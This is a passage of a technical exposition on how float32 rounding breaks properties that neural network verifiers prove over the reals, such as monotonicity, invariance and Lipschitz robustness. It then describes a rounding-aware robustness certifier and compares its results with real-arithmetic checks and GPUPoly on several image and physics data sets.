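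Counterexamples for trained networks can also fail to carry over to float32. Manino and colleagues translated networks from VNN-Comp into C and reran the counterexamples that verifiers had reported. For 206 of 208 properties, at least one counterexample also caused a violation in the float32 program. For the other two, none did (five were reported for one property and six for the other). Other inputs may still violate those two properties in float32, and rounding inside the verifiers may have produced counterexamples that were never valid over the reals.

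### Strict and weak inequalities

At $\hat{x}$, rounding to zero affects both weak and strict inequalities. The exact value of $1 - 3\hat{x}$ is $-2^{-25}$, but float32 with separate rounding gives 0. The requirement $1 - 3x \ge 0$ is therefore false for the exact value and true for the computed one, and the reverse holds for $3x - 1 > 0$. Szász and colleagues describe this in terms of the sets of inputs that satisfy the property. Because the deployed network rounds some negative outputs to zero, neither its set of safe inputs nor the theoretical network's is a subset of the other.

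For a single operation, the damage is limited. Correct rounding preserves order, in the sense that $a \le b$ implies $\mathrm{fl}(a) \le \mathrm{fl}(b)$, and zero rounds to itself. A single rounding can turn a negative number into zero, but never into a positive number. After several operations that protection is gone. In float32, $2^{24} + 3$ is a tie that rounds up to $2^{24} + 4$, so

$$\big((2^{24} + 3) - 2^{24}\big) - 3.5$$

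comes out as $0.5$, although its exact value is $-0.5$. Replacing $\ge$ with $>$ therefore deals with ties but not with larger errors.

### SoftSign is not monotone in float32

SoftSign is an activation function that networks sometimes use as a cheaper replacement for the sigmoid:

$$\mathrm{softsign}(x) = \frac{x}{|x| + 1}.$$

The softsign function, $x/(1+|x|)$, never decreases over the reals, but Manino and colleagues show that the obvious one-line C implementation does decrease in float32. At $x = 15$ it returns $0.9375$, and at the slightly larger input $15.00000286$ it returns $0.93749994$.

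Rounding in the denominator causes this. The gap between float32 numbers is $h = 2^{-20}$ just below 16 and $2h$ just above it, so $|x| + 1$ is rounded for every second input. The table lists five consecutive float32 inputs. Its last two columns give the distance of the result from $0.9375$, in units of the local gap, $2^{-24}$.

| Input | Computed denominator | Exact SoftSign | Computed SoftSign |
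|---|---|---|---|
| $15$ | $16$ | 0 | 0 |
| $15 + h$ | $16$ (rounded down) | +0.06 | +1 |
| $15 + 2h$ | $16 + 2h$ | +0.13 | 0 |
| $15 + 3h$ | $16 + 4h$ (rounded up) | +0.19 | −1 |
| $15 + 4h$ | $16 + 4h$ | +0.25 | 0 |

The exact function rises by about a sixteenth of a gap at each step, while the computed one moves up and down by a whole gap. Manino and colleagues report the pair in the first and fourth rows.

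Rounding preserves order, but it can still destroy the monotonicity of $x/(1 + x)$ because $x$ appears twice in the formula. As $x$ increases, the larger numerator raises the quotient while the larger denominator lowers it, and rounding can make the second effect outweigh the first. For $x \ge 0$, the formula $1 - 1/(1 + x)$ defines the same real function but uses $x$ only once. Each of its steps preserves or reverses order, even after rounding, so its float32 result never decreases as $x$ increases. However, it returns 0 for very small positive inputs, where the first formula is accurate.

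The same reasoning applies to some whole networks. If every weight is non-negative and the activation is ReLU, each multiplication and addition preserves order, so the fixed-order float32 network is monotone, just like the real-valued one.

Functions other than SoftSign also lose textbook properties in float32. To build their benchmark, Manino and colleagues wrote 58 checks of such properties for eight functions in the C mathematical library and tested them against all possible float32 inputs. Of these, 42 held, as did 44 of 57 similar checks for ten activation functions. The checks included monotonicity, symmetry, bounds such as $e^x \ge x + 1$, and inverse relations such as $\log(e^x) = x$. The totals depend on which properties they chose and, for functions like the exponential, on the math library used.

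Some failures are easy to predict. In float32, the relation $\log(e^x) = x$ fails at $x = 100$, where the exponential overflows, and at $x = 2^{-30}$, where the exponential rounds to 1 and the logarithm returns 0. Periodicity is hard to state exactly because $2\pi$ is not a float32 number.

### Nearby inputs and distant outputs

Many robustness arguments rely on a Lipschitz constant, a number $L$ such that $|f(x) - f(y)| \le L\,\|x - y\|$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. The short certification check that Murray studies multiplies such a constant by the radius $\varepsilon$. The smallest Lipschitz constant of $f(x) = x + 1$ over the reals is 1.

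In float32, take $x = 2^{-24}$ and the next number up, $y = 2^{-24} + 2^{-47}$. The sum $1 + x$ is a tie between $1$ and $1 + 2^{-23}$, and rounds to $1$. The sum $1 + y$ is just above the halfway point, so it rounds to $1 + 2^{-23}$. The inputs differ by $2^{-47}$ and the outputs by $2^{-23}$, a ratio of $2^{24}$, or about 17 million.

Murray concludes that no Lipschitz constant describes a network's floating-point execution, since rounding can push two outputs apart by a fixed distance even when the inputs are as close as the format allows. A function with finitely many inputs and finite outputs does always have a Lipschitz constant, because there are only finitely many ratios of output distance to input distance, but here the constant is far too large to use. With $L = 2^{24}$ and a radius of 0.3, the check would accept an input only if its margin exceeded 5 million.

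Using the real-valued constant and ignoring rounding does not work, because $L\varepsilon$ approaches zero as the radius shrinks but the rounding error does not. Murray searched near the decision boundaries of three trained image classifiers and found inputs that a real-arithmetic certifier accepted even though the network, run in float32, classified a neighbour within the radius differently. The radii ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. For the same networks, they ranged from about $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ in half precision and were below $10^{-14}$ in double precision. The float32 radii are too small to matter in practice, but all the radii scale with the format's rounding error, as the argument predicts.

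Every function on float32 inputs is continuous in the textbook sense, because the gaps between float32 numbers give each input a neighbourhood that contains no other input. This makes the property true but useless, and the consequences it has over the reals can still fail. For example, a continuous real function that changes sign must pass through zero, but $3x - 1$ computed with an FMA goes from $-2^{-24}$ to $2^{-25}$ between two adjacent float32 inputs without ever being zero.

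### Lost symmetries and broken equalities

Some networks take a set as input, such as the points in a laser scan, and their output should not depend on the order in which a file lists the elements. *Deep Sets* (2017) describes the standard design, in which the network transforms each element separately, adds the results (sum pooling) and processes the total further. Over the reals, the order of the elements does not change the sum, so it does not change the output. But a float32 program that adds the transformed elements in the order it receives them can return different totals for the same set, as the three-term neuron did.

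Graph networks have the same problem, since each node adds up information from its neighbours. *Expressive Power of Graph Transformers via Logic* (2025) points out that an implementation stores the nodes in some order that is not part of the graph. If the program sums in that order, two copies of the same graph can produce different outputs. The paper instead defines the sum by adding the terms in increasing order of value, so the result depends only on which numbers occur and how often.

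Sorting the terms before adding them makes a floating-point sum independent of their input order, but negating every term may then no longer negate the sum. In increasing order, $-2^{24}, 1, 2^{24}$ add up to 1. Negating every term gives the sorted sequence $-2^{24}, -1, 2^{24}$. The first addition, $-2^{24} - 1$, is a tie that rounds to $-2^{24}$, so the total is 0 instead of $-1$. Adding the terms in a fixed order of positions would preserve the sign symmetry, because rounding to nearest treats positive and negative numbers alike, whereas sorting reverses the order of addition when the signs change.

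The same paper also proves that every floating-point format has a number $k$ such that, in a sorted sum, copies of a value beyond the $k$-th do not affect the total. In float32, a node that adds up a 1 from each neighbour gets the same total from $2^{24}$ neighbours as from $2^{24} + 1$. Max pooling, which keeps the largest value instead of the sum, avoids these problems because it never rounds.

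Exact equalities are just as fragile. Mathematicians sometimes build networks from small components that compute a known function, and one such component is

$$\mu(x, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\mathrm{relu}(x+y) - \mathrm{relu}(-x-y) - \mathrm{relu}(x-y) - \mathrm{relu}(y-x)\big).$$

Over the reals, $\mu(x, y)$ is always the smaller of $x$ and $y$. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, note that this fails in floating point. In float32 with $x = 1$ and $y = 2^{-25}$, both $x + y$ and $x - y$ round to 1, so they cancel and $\mu$ returns 0 instead of $2^{-25}$. The absolute error is tiny but the relative error is 100 per cent, so a proof that uses $\mu$ as an exact minimum does not carry over to floating point.

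### What rounding adds

Rounding also lets networks compute functions that they cannot compute over the reals. A real-valued network without activation functions is a single affine map, however many layers it has. Suppose a network has one layer that adds 1 to its input $x$ and another that then subtracts 1. Over the reals it returns $x$, but in float32 it returns 0 for every $x$ from 0 to $2^{-24}$ and $2^{-23}$ for larger $x$ below $3 \times 2^{-24}$. Multiplying the result by $2^{23}$ gives a step from 0 to 1, using only additions and multiplications.

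Hwang and colleagues proved that networks built on steps of this kind can represent anything. Let $f$ be any function from $\mathbb{R}^d$ to $\mathbb{R}$, continuous or not, and let $\hat{f}$ be the same function with its values rounded to floating point. Then some floating-point network $\nu$ satisfies

$$\nu^{\sharp}(B) = \big[\min \hat{f}(B),\ \max \hat{f}(B)\big]$$

for every box $B$ of floating-point inputs inside $[-1, 1]^d$. Here $\nu^{\sharp}(B)$ is the output range that interval analysis computes for the box, and the right-hand side stands for the floating-point numbers between the two values. If the box is a single point, the equation becomes $\nu(x) = \hat{f}(x)$, so the network reproduces the rounded function exactly. For larger boxes, interval analysis usually overestimates the range of a network's outputs, but for this network it gives exactly the right lower and upper limits.

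The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The format has at least 5 exponent bits and at least 3 stored significand bits, and the number of stored significand bits is not too large relative to the exponent range. Float32, half precision and bfloat16 all qualify.
- Every operation rounds to nearest with ties to even, and each unit adds its products from left to right and the bias last.
- The activation function returns exactly zero at one point and a value of moderate size at another, and stays between the two values in between.
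- Somewhere, the activation function has two adjacent inputs whose values separate everything to their left from everything to their right, and it does not change too steeply on either side.

The identity function and correctly rounded versions of ReLU, GELU, sigmoid and tanh all meet the conditions on the activation function. The theorem's interval analysis rounds its endpoints to nearest, as the network does, whereas PyRAT rounds them outwards. The analysis therefore encloses the float32 sums computed in this particular order, not the exact sums, so the theorem is about networks that sum in a fixed order.

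The proof depends on rounding error. The first step is to build a network that uses roundoff to map every input up to some threshold to one number and every larger input to another. Combining such thresholds gives a network that detects whether an input lies in a given box, and combining boxes gives one that detects any set of inputs. The final network goes through the possible output values in increasing order and adds a small amount for each value that the target function reaches. The weights cannot express these amounts exactly, but if the approximations are close enough, each partial sum rounds to the right value.

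A theorem by Hwang and colleagues implies that if any robust floating-point classifier exists, then some floating-point network makes the same predictions and can be proved robust by simple interval analysis. In practice, provably robust networks are much less accurate than ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, Hwang and colleagues cite accuracies below 63 per cent for the best provably robust networks and above 99 per cent for ordinary ones. Their theorem rules out the explanation that floating-point networks cannot represent a provably robust classifier.

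But the theorem only shows that a suitable network exists. It provides no training method, and the network in the proof is enormous. The step that detects a set of inputs uses one component for every box inside the set. Even with a single float32 input, where the boxes are intervals, $[-1, 1]$ contains about $2 \times 10^{18}$ of them with float32 endpoints.

Programs with only floating-point additions, multiplications and constants, and no branches or loops, can compute the same results as any terminating program that takes finite floating-point numbers and returns finite or infinite ones. Merging two consecutive layers with no activation function between them may therefore change the function a float32 network computes, even though it leaves the real-valued network unchanged.

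*Expressive Power of Floating-Point Neural Networks with Arbitrary Reduction Orders* proves the simpler claim, that a network can match any function point by point, without requiring left-to-right sums. It shows that four layers are enough, and for ReLU or the identity in float32 it covers all inputs between $-2^{126}$ and $2^{126}$. For sigmoid and tanh it also allows implementations that are not correctly rounded. The weights may depend on the summation order, so the theorem covers each fixed-order network separately but not the any-order network, which would need one set of weights that works in every order.

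Floating point can also reduce what networks can represent. Over the reals, networks with a cosine activation can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. The same paper proves that float32 networks with a correctly rounded cosine cannot represent any function on $[-2^{26}, 2^{26}]$ that takes different values at 0 and at $2^{-149}$, the smallest positive float32 number. Distinguishing these two inputs would require a first-layer weight so large that it would cause overflow for the largest inputs in the range. With smaller weights, any bias small enough to keep the difference from being rounded away leaves both inputs to the cosine so close to zero that their cosines round to 1.

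### Slack and tolerance

Each of the properties above has a version that still holds under rounding. Let $\hat{f}$ be the computed function, and suppose that some number $D$ satisfies $|\hat{f}(x) - f(x)| \le D$ for every float32 input $x$ in the region. Establishing such a bound requires proving, among other things, that nothing overflows.

A strict inequality can stay as written if it has enough slack. If $f(x) > D$ throughout the region, then $\hat{f}(x) > 0$ there. For the network $g$ with separate rounding, $D = 2^{-23}$ is large enough for this implication to hold on $[0, 1]$. Since $g(x) = 3\,|x - 1/3|$ over the reals, the computed value is positive for every float32 input in that interval more than about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ away from $1/3$. Robustness is also a strict inequality property because it requires every margin to be strictly positive.

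Monotonicity, invariance, equality and continuity have no slack to use up, because each of them requires two quantities to agree or allows them to be arbitrarily close. They need a tolerance in the statement itself. When a property compares two computed values, each can be wrong by $D$, so the tolerance is $2D$:

| Property | Over the reals | Restated for the computed function |
|---|---|---|
| Strict inequality | $f(x) > 0$ | $\hat{f}(x) > 0$, provided that $f(x) > D$ |
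| Weak inequality | $f(x) \ge 0$ | $\hat{f}(x) \ge -D$ |
| Monotonicity | $x \le y$ implies $f(x) \le f(y)$ | $x \le y$ implies $\hat{f}(x) \le \hat{f}(y) + 2D$ |
| Invariance under a reordering $\pi$ | $f(\pi x) = f(x)$ | $\lvert\hat{f}(\pi x) - \hat{f}(x)\rvert \le 2D$ |
| Equality of two networks | $f(x) = k(x)$ | $\lvert\hat{f}(x) - \hat{k}(x)\rvert \le D_f + D_k$ |
| Lipschitz continuity | $\lvert f(x) - f(y)\rvert \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert$ | $\lvert\hat{f}(x) - \hat{f}(y)\rvert \le L\,\lVert x - y\rVert + 2D$ |

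The tolerance in the last row cannot be smaller in general. For $x + 1$ near $x = 2^{-24}$, the deviation is at most $2^{-24}$. The restated bound for the two adjacent inputs is therefore $2^{-47} + 2^{-23}$, and their outputs differ by $2^{-23}$.

For SoftSign, the rounding errors of the addition and the division together give $D = 2^{-23}$, so the computed function can never drop by more than $2^{-22}$ as its input increases. The original monotonicity property also holds for inputs that are far enough apart. Near 15, the exact function has a slope of $1/256$, so it rises by more than $2^{-22}$ once two inputs differ by slightly more than $2^{-14}$ (about 0.00006), and the larger input then always gets the larger output.

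## Carrying a real-valued proof over to float32

The restated properties above all assume a deviation bound. With such a bound, a proof about the real-valued network also yields a proof about the float32 network if the real-valued margins are large enough. For robustness at $x^*$ with predicted class $c$, the argument has three premises, in which a hat marks values computed in float32.

1. Over the reals, every margin stays above a known level: $m_j(x) \ge \mu_j$ for every $x$ in the ball and every $j \ne c$.
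2. Rounding shifts each margin by less than that level: $|\hat m_j(x) - m_j(x)| \le E_j < \mu_j$ for every float32 input $x$ in the ball.
3. No operation overflows on any float32 input in the ball.

The conclusion takes one line:

$$\hat m_j(x) \ \ge\ m_j(x) - E_j \ \ge\ \mu_j - E_j \ >\ 0.$$

Every computed margin is positive, so the float32 network assigns class $c$ to every input it can receive from the ball. Here $\hat m_j$ is the exact difference between two float32 scores. The program compares the scores without subtracting them, so the margin adds no rounding error.

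A verifier's usual answer of "true" does not establish the first premise, because it means only that the margins are positive, not how large they are. One remedy is to give the verifier the stronger property $m_j(x) > E_j$ to prove. Any theoretically sound verifier can then establish the premise, even if its developers never considered float32.

The second premise is harder to establish because it must hold at every point of the ball. Comparing a float32 run with a more precise run at $x^*$ measures the deviation only at that input, and it may be larger elsewhere in the ball. The third premise is stated separately because $E_j$ comes from the standard error model, which fails on overflow.

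### Rounding error in a dot product

Almost all the rounding in a ReLU network happens in dot products, so $E_j$ starts there. Suppose a unit computes $s = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i$ in float32, and leave underflow aside for the moment. Rounding the product $w_i x_i$ multiplies it by some $1 + \delta$ with $|\delta| \le u$. Each later addition that involves this product, alone or inside a partial sum, multiplies it by another factor of the same kind. Adding $n$ terms takes $n - 1$ additions, so each product collects at most $n$ factors, including the one from its own multiplication. The computed sum is therefore

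$$\hat s = \sum_{i=1}^n w_i x_i (1 + \theta_i), \qquad |\theta_i| \le (1+u)^n - 1 \le \frac{nu}{1 - nu} = \gamma_n,$$

as long as $nu < 1$. The second inequality follows from $(1+u)^n \le e^{nu} \le 1/(1-nu)$. Subtracting the exact sum gives

$$|\hat s - s| \le \gamma_n \sum_{i=1}^n |w_i x_i|.$$

This bound holds in every summation order. The order affects which factors multiply each product, but no product has more than $n$ of them. Fused multiply-adds also satisfy the bound, because they round once where separate operations round twice.

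For the 784 products of a first-layer unit on a 28-by-28-pixel image, $\gamma_{784}$ is about $4.7 \times 10^{-5}$. If the absolute values of the products add up to 10, the computed sum is within about $5 \times 10^{-4}$ of the exact one. If they add up to $10^6$, the bound is about 47. The formula does not include $s$ itself, so the bound is still about 47 when the terms mostly cancel and $s$ is only 3. For the three-term neuron, whose terms also mostly cancel, the absolute values add up to $2^{25} + 1$ and the bound is about 6, while the actual error is 0 or 1, depending on the order of addition.

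Fixing the order of summation allows a smaller error bound. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) gives one for sums from left to right. The last product passes through only one addition, so its constant is $\gamma_2$, while the first two products have $\gamma_n$. For products of similar size, this roughly halves the total bound. Adding in pairs reduces it much more. With 784 terms, each product passes through at most 10 additions, which gives $\gamma_{11}$, about 70 times smaller than $\gamma_{784}$. A proof that must cover every summation order in the float32 network cannot use either improvement.

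The same paper also derives bounds that hold with a chosen probability, by treating the rounding errors as independent and random with mean zero. Errors of opposite sign then partly cancel, and for products of similar size the bound grows roughly with $\sqrt{n}$, which is 28 for 784 terms. This bound is probably closer to the actual rounding error on a typical input. But it cannot serve as the second premise, because the ball may contain an input for which most of the errors have the same sign, and robustness has to hold there too.

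### A verified certifier for the real-valued network

The certifier with a machine-checked proof, which makes no rounding errors of its own, supplies the first premise. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) apply the short check $m_j(x^*) > L_j\,\varepsilon$, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm. They compute $L_j$ from the weights. The *spectral norm* $\|W\|$ of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, and ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors. Multiplying the norms of the hidden layers therefore bounds how far apart two inputs can drift by the last hidden layer. If $w_c$ and $w_j$ are the rows of the output matrix for the two classes, then

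$$L_j = \|w_c - w_j\| \prod_{\ell} \|W_\ell\|$$

bounds how fast the margin can change.

The proof needs upper bounds on the spectral norms. Power iteration approaches a norm from below, so stopping early gives a value that is too small. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which starts with a matrix $A$ and repeatedly multiplies the current matrix by its transpose on the left, squaring the spectral norm each time. After $k$ steps, they compute the Frobenius norm of the resulting matrix, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries and is never smaller than its spectral norm. The $2^k$-th root of this value is an upper bound on the spectral norm of $A$ and tightens as $k$ grows.

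Tobler and colleagues examined an earlier, unverified implementation by Leino and colleagues and found errors that show why this care is needed. On a digit classifier whose weights they had rescaled, a bug made the Lipschitz constants far too small. The implementation reported 98.42 per cent of 10,000 test images as correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58, but Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples for 8,682 of the images it had certified. For a network with extremely small weights, rounding inside the implementation produced Lipschitz constants of zero, so it certified every input at every radius.

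Tobler and colleagues wrote and verified their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier. Dafny's type for real numbers compiles to exact fractions, and the theorem uses this type for both the network and the certifier. In their experiments, however, the certifier receives scores from a floating-point run of the network. The theorem assumes these scores are exact, which is already slightly wrong at $x^*$. Tobler and colleagues identify the gap between real and floating-point arithmetic as a problem for future research.

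### Murray's check for float32 execution

Murray closes this gap for float32 networks that follow the standard error model. Because float32 execution has no usable Lipschitz constant, the argument switches to real arithmetic to get from $x^*$ to another point $x$ in the ball:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\hat m_j(x) &\ge m_j(x) - E_j^{\text{ball}} \\
&\ge m_j(x^*) - L_j\,\varepsilon - E_j^{\text{ball}} \\
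&\ge \hat m_j(x^*) - E_j^{\text{ctr}} - L_j\,\varepsilon - E_j^{\text{ball}}.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first step replaces the computed margin at $x$ with the exact one, the second uses the real-valued Lipschitz constant, and the third returns to the computed margin at $x^*$, which the certifier can observe. The new check is

$$\hat m_j(x^*) > L_j\,\varepsilon + E_j^{\text{ctr}} + E_j^{\text{ball}} \quad \text{for every } j \ne c.$$

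The check allows for rounding error twice, once at the centre of the ball and once at its worst point. Any input that passes it also passes the real-arithmetic check.

To compute the two error terms, Murray follows two numbers through the layers. The radius $r_\ell$ bounds the length of the exact activation vector $z_\ell$ for every input in the ball, and $D_\ell$ bounds its distance from the computed vector $\hat z_\ell$. They start at $r_0 = \|x^*\| + \varepsilon$ and $D_0 = 0$, since a float32 input enters both networks unchanged. For a ReLU layer with $n$ inputs,

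$$r_\ell = \|W_\ell\|\, r_{\ell-1} + \|b_\ell\|,$$

$$D_\ell = \big(\|W_\ell\| + \kappa\,\|\,|W_\ell|\,\|\big) D_{\ell-1} + \kappa\,\|\,|W_\ell|\,\|\, r_{\ell-1} + u\,\|b_\ell\| + \eta_\ell.$$

$|W_\ell|$ is the matrix of absolute weights, and $\kappa = (1+u)^{n+1} - 1$ allows one more rounding per product than the dot-product bound does, because adding the bias introduces another rounding. The first term of $D_\ell$ carries forward the deviation from earlier layers, and the second adds the new rounding error, which is proportional to the size of the activations. The last term, $\eta_\ell$, accounts for underflow and is below $10^{-40}$ for the layers in Murray's experiments.

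The output layer needs a slightly different formula, because a margin involves two scores. With $h$ for the last hidden layer and $v = |w_c| + |w_j|$, the error in the margin is at most

$$E_j = \big(\|w_c - w_j\| + \kappa\|v\|\big) D_h + \kappa\|v\|\, r_h + u\big(|b_c| + |b_j|\big) + \eta.$$

The two scores are rounded separately, so their rounding errors may not cancel even where their weights do. This is why $v$ adds the absolute weights instead of subtracting one row from the other. Starting the recursion at $r_0 = \|x^*\| + \varepsilon$ gives $E_j^{\text{ball}}$, and starting it at $r_0 = \|x^*\|$ gives $E_j^{\text{ctr}}$.

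The result allows the products to be summed in any order, but it has two restrictions. First, the kernel has to add the bias last, because the term $u\,\|b_\ell\|$ accounts for only one rounding of the bias. A kernel that starts its running total with the bias could round it $n$ times. This doesn't affect the networks of Tobler and colleagues, which have no biases. Second, the version of the theory that Murray checked in the proof assistant Rocq assumes a fixed sequential order, and the extension to all orders rests on the textbook argument about counting factors.

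### Overflow, activations and rounding modes

Murray rules out overflow with the same two numbers. In any order, no partial sum of a dot product can exceed the sum of its absolute products by more than a factor of $1 + \gamma_n$. That sum is at most the length of the weight row times the length of the computed activation vector, which is at most $r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1}$. If $w_{\ell,i}$ are the rows of $W_\ell$, the layer cannot overflow if

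$$\max_i \|w_{\ell,i}\|\,(r_{\ell-1} + D_{\ell-1})(1 + \gamma_n) + \max_i |b_{\ell,i}|$$

plus a tiny allowance for underflow stays below the largest finite float32 number, about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$. A similar condition covers the largest single product.

The certifier can avoid circularity by alternating between the overflow check and the deviation bound, from the first layer to the last. The check at layer $\ell$ needs only $D_{\ell-1}$, and $D_0$ is zero. Once the check passes, the certifier can calculate $D_\ell$, which assumes that layer $\ell$ does not overflow. Every network Murray evaluated passed the overflow checks easily in float32 and in double precision.

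The activation function must act on each entry separately, map zero to zero, have a known Lipschitz constant and be computed without rounding. ReLU, the absolute value and a clipped linear function qualify, but sigmoid and tanh do not because their implementations round. Murray expects each batch normalisation step, residual connection or activation that rounds to add one term to the bound, but has not proved this.

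Arithmetic must round to nearest with ties to even and keep subnormal numbers. This excludes TensorFlow's ordinary float32 execution, which replaced subnormal values with zero when Murray tested individual additions and multiplications. TensorFlow did the same in double precision and offered no supported way to turn this off. An appendix extends the theory to such runtimes by raising the absolute error of each operation from $2^{-150}$ to $2^{-126}$, which is still negligible for float32. This extension has only a written proof. For the experiments, Murray avoided the problem by running the networks one operation at a time in NumPy.

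### Measuring part of the deviation

The recursion assumes that every layer stretches its input by the largest possible factor and that every rounding error has the worst possible effect. Before deployment, a developer can replace some of these assumptions with measurements by running the network in double precision, which represents every float32 weight exactly.

Murray's first refinement measures the deviation at the centre. The distance between the float32 and double-precision activations at $x^*$ does not by itself bound the distance to the exact activations, since the double-precision run also rounds. Murray therefore adds the worst-case bound for double precision:

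$$D_h^{\text{ctr}} = \|\hat z_h(x^*) - \hat z_h^{64}(x^*)\| + D_h^{64}.$$

The extra term is small because the unit roundoff of double precision is $2^{-53}$.

The second refinement replaces the radii. Repeated multiplication by spectral norms usually makes $r_\ell$ much larger than any activation vector the network produces. Murray instead takes the length of the activation vector measured at $x^*$ and adds the greatest distance it can move within the ball:

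$$r_\ell^{\text{meas}} = \|\hat z_\ell^{64}(x^*)\| + \varepsilon \prod_{k \le \ell} \|W_k\| + D_\ell^{64}.$$

The result is still a proof about the whole ball, since the middle term covers the inputs that nobody measured.

### Whether a conservative check already absorbs rounding

$L_j$ is a global constant that overestimates how fast the margin changes near most inputs, so the real-arithmetic check already requires more margin than necessary. That surplus might be larger than any rounding error, so the extra error terms might seem unnecessary.

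The surplus isn't enough at small radii, because it shrinks along with $L_j\,\varepsilon$. The verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues issued the false certificates described earlier, at radii up to about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ on ordinary float32 networks. To find them, Murray started from a test image, located the decision boundary with a standard attack, and searched for a certified input and a differently classified neighbour. The search produced 30 such pairs for each of three networks and each of three number formats. An independent check in exact fractions confirmed the distances and the certificates.

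These radii are far smaller than any a user would ask for, so Murray also tested certificates at the standard radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141 for the three image data sets. This search started from the certified test images themselves and considered only neighbours with ordinary 8-bit pixel values. It refuted none of the certificates for the ordinary networks. This does not prove that those certificates all hold, but the objection may well be right in practice for these networks.

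It fails for altered networks. Murray gave the same three networks large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. Adding a constant to a function does not change how fast it varies, so the Lipschitz constant stays the same. But the sums of absolute values in the dot products grow, and the rounding error grows with them, as in the example where the bound was 47. At the standard radii, the search refuted the certificates of 24 test images for MNIST (handwritten digits), 204 for Fashion MNIST (items of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10.

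The check with error terms rejected all of these false certificates, including those at tiny radii. It certified nothing on the altered networks at the standard radii, so it also rejected any images there that were robust. The surplus in $L_j$ may be enough protection for a developer who trained the network, but someone who downloaded the weights has no such assurance without a bound that depends on the size of the terms.

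### The cost in certified inputs

Murray compared the two checks on complete test sets. Besides the three image data sets, the experiments used HIGGS, a particle physics task with 28 measurements per input and two classes, and the 62-class (ByClass) and 47-class (Balanced) versions of EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters. The table shows the percentage of test inputs that each check certified. The second-to-last column includes the first refinement, and the last column includes both.

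| Data set | Radius | Real arithmetic | Float32, worst case | Float32, centre measured | Float32, both refinements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.62 | 95.65 |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.80 | 82.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12 | 18.90 | 30.14 | 32.95 |
| HIGGS | 0.1 | 82.88 | 76.76 | 78.21 | 81.62 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 0.3 | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.59 | 85.66 |
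| EMNIST Balanced | 0.3 | 77.75 | 74.06 | 75.80 | 76.24 |

On five of the six data sets, the worst-case float32 check certifies between 0.2 and 6.1 percentage points fewer inputs than the real-arithmetic check. On CIFAR-10 it certifies 27.2 points fewer, a loss of more than half of all certificates. Using the measurements recovers about half of that loss.

The EMNIST ByClass network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only 1.2 points, so size alone does not explain the CIFAR-10 result. Murray attributes the difference to the ratio $r_0/\varepsilon$, which is 35 for EMNIST ByClass and 207 for CIFAR-10. Rounding error grows with the length of the input vector, while $L_j\,\varepsilon$ grows with the radius. The two error terms together averaged 8 per cent of $L_j\,\varepsilon$ for EMNIST ByClass and 109 per cent for CIFAR-10.

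A rough calculation for the first layer shows the effect. Suppose $\|\,|W_1|\,\|$ is ten times $\|W_1\|$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so $\kappa$ is about $1.8 \times 10^{-4}$, and $r_0$ is about 29. The layer's rounding error is then at most about $0.053\,\|W_1\|$, while moving the input by the full radius changes the layer's output by at most $0.141\,\|W_1\|$. For EMNIST, with 784 input values and $r_0$ about 10.6, the two bounds are $0.005\,\|W_1\|$ and $0.3\,\|W_1\|$. Comparing the two networks does not fully isolate the effect of $r_0/\varepsilon$, because CIFAR-10's larger number of input values also makes $\kappa$ four times larger.

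The real-arithmetic check was already weak on CIFAR-10. It certified 46.1 per cent of the test images as robust, and attacks showed that at least 33.4 per cent are not. The remaining 20.5 per cent were neither certified nor successfully attacked, so the global Lipschitz constant is probably loose there.

Width has a smaller effect. Murray trained HIGGS networks with 128 to 1,024 units per hidden layer, and the loss from the worst-case check rose from 0.4 to 5.9 points. With both refinements, the loss stayed at or below 1.4 points.

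Certifying one input took between 2 and 16 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the network and the refinements. The spectral norms must be calculated once per network. For CIFAR-10, Tobler and colleagues did this in exact fractions, which took about 19 hours on an older laptop. Murray runs the large matrix products in double precision, bounds the rounding error of each product with the same dot-product formula, and adds the bound to the result. This takes 19.5 seconds and gives almost identical norms.

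### Comparison with ERAN

ERAN's verifier DeepPoly instead accounts for the deployed network's rounding as it computes bounds. It bounds each unit by affine expressions in the units of the previous layer, substitutes these back to the input, and widens the result at each product to cover rounding. Murray used GPUPoly, the GPU version of DeepPoly.

ERAN limits the change to each pixel, so for the comparison Murray gave it the largest box that fits inside the Euclidean ball, which is easier to certify. GPUPoly's setting for float32 networks also runs the analysis itself in float32, and the rounding this introduces eliminates almost every certificate on four of the five networks, all except MNIST. Murray therefore modified GPUPoly to run the analysis in double precision and account for float32 rounding in the products. The modified version underestimates the rounding in the additions, so it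 is not sound for float32 and its results are too favourable to ERAN.

The table gives verified robust accuracy, the percentage of test inputs that are both correctly classified and certified. The second column includes both refinements.

| Data set | Lipschitz check, real | Lipschitz check, float32 | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, float32 (modified) | GPUPoly, float32 (as shipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
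| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST ByClass | 75.37 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST Balanced | 71.25 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

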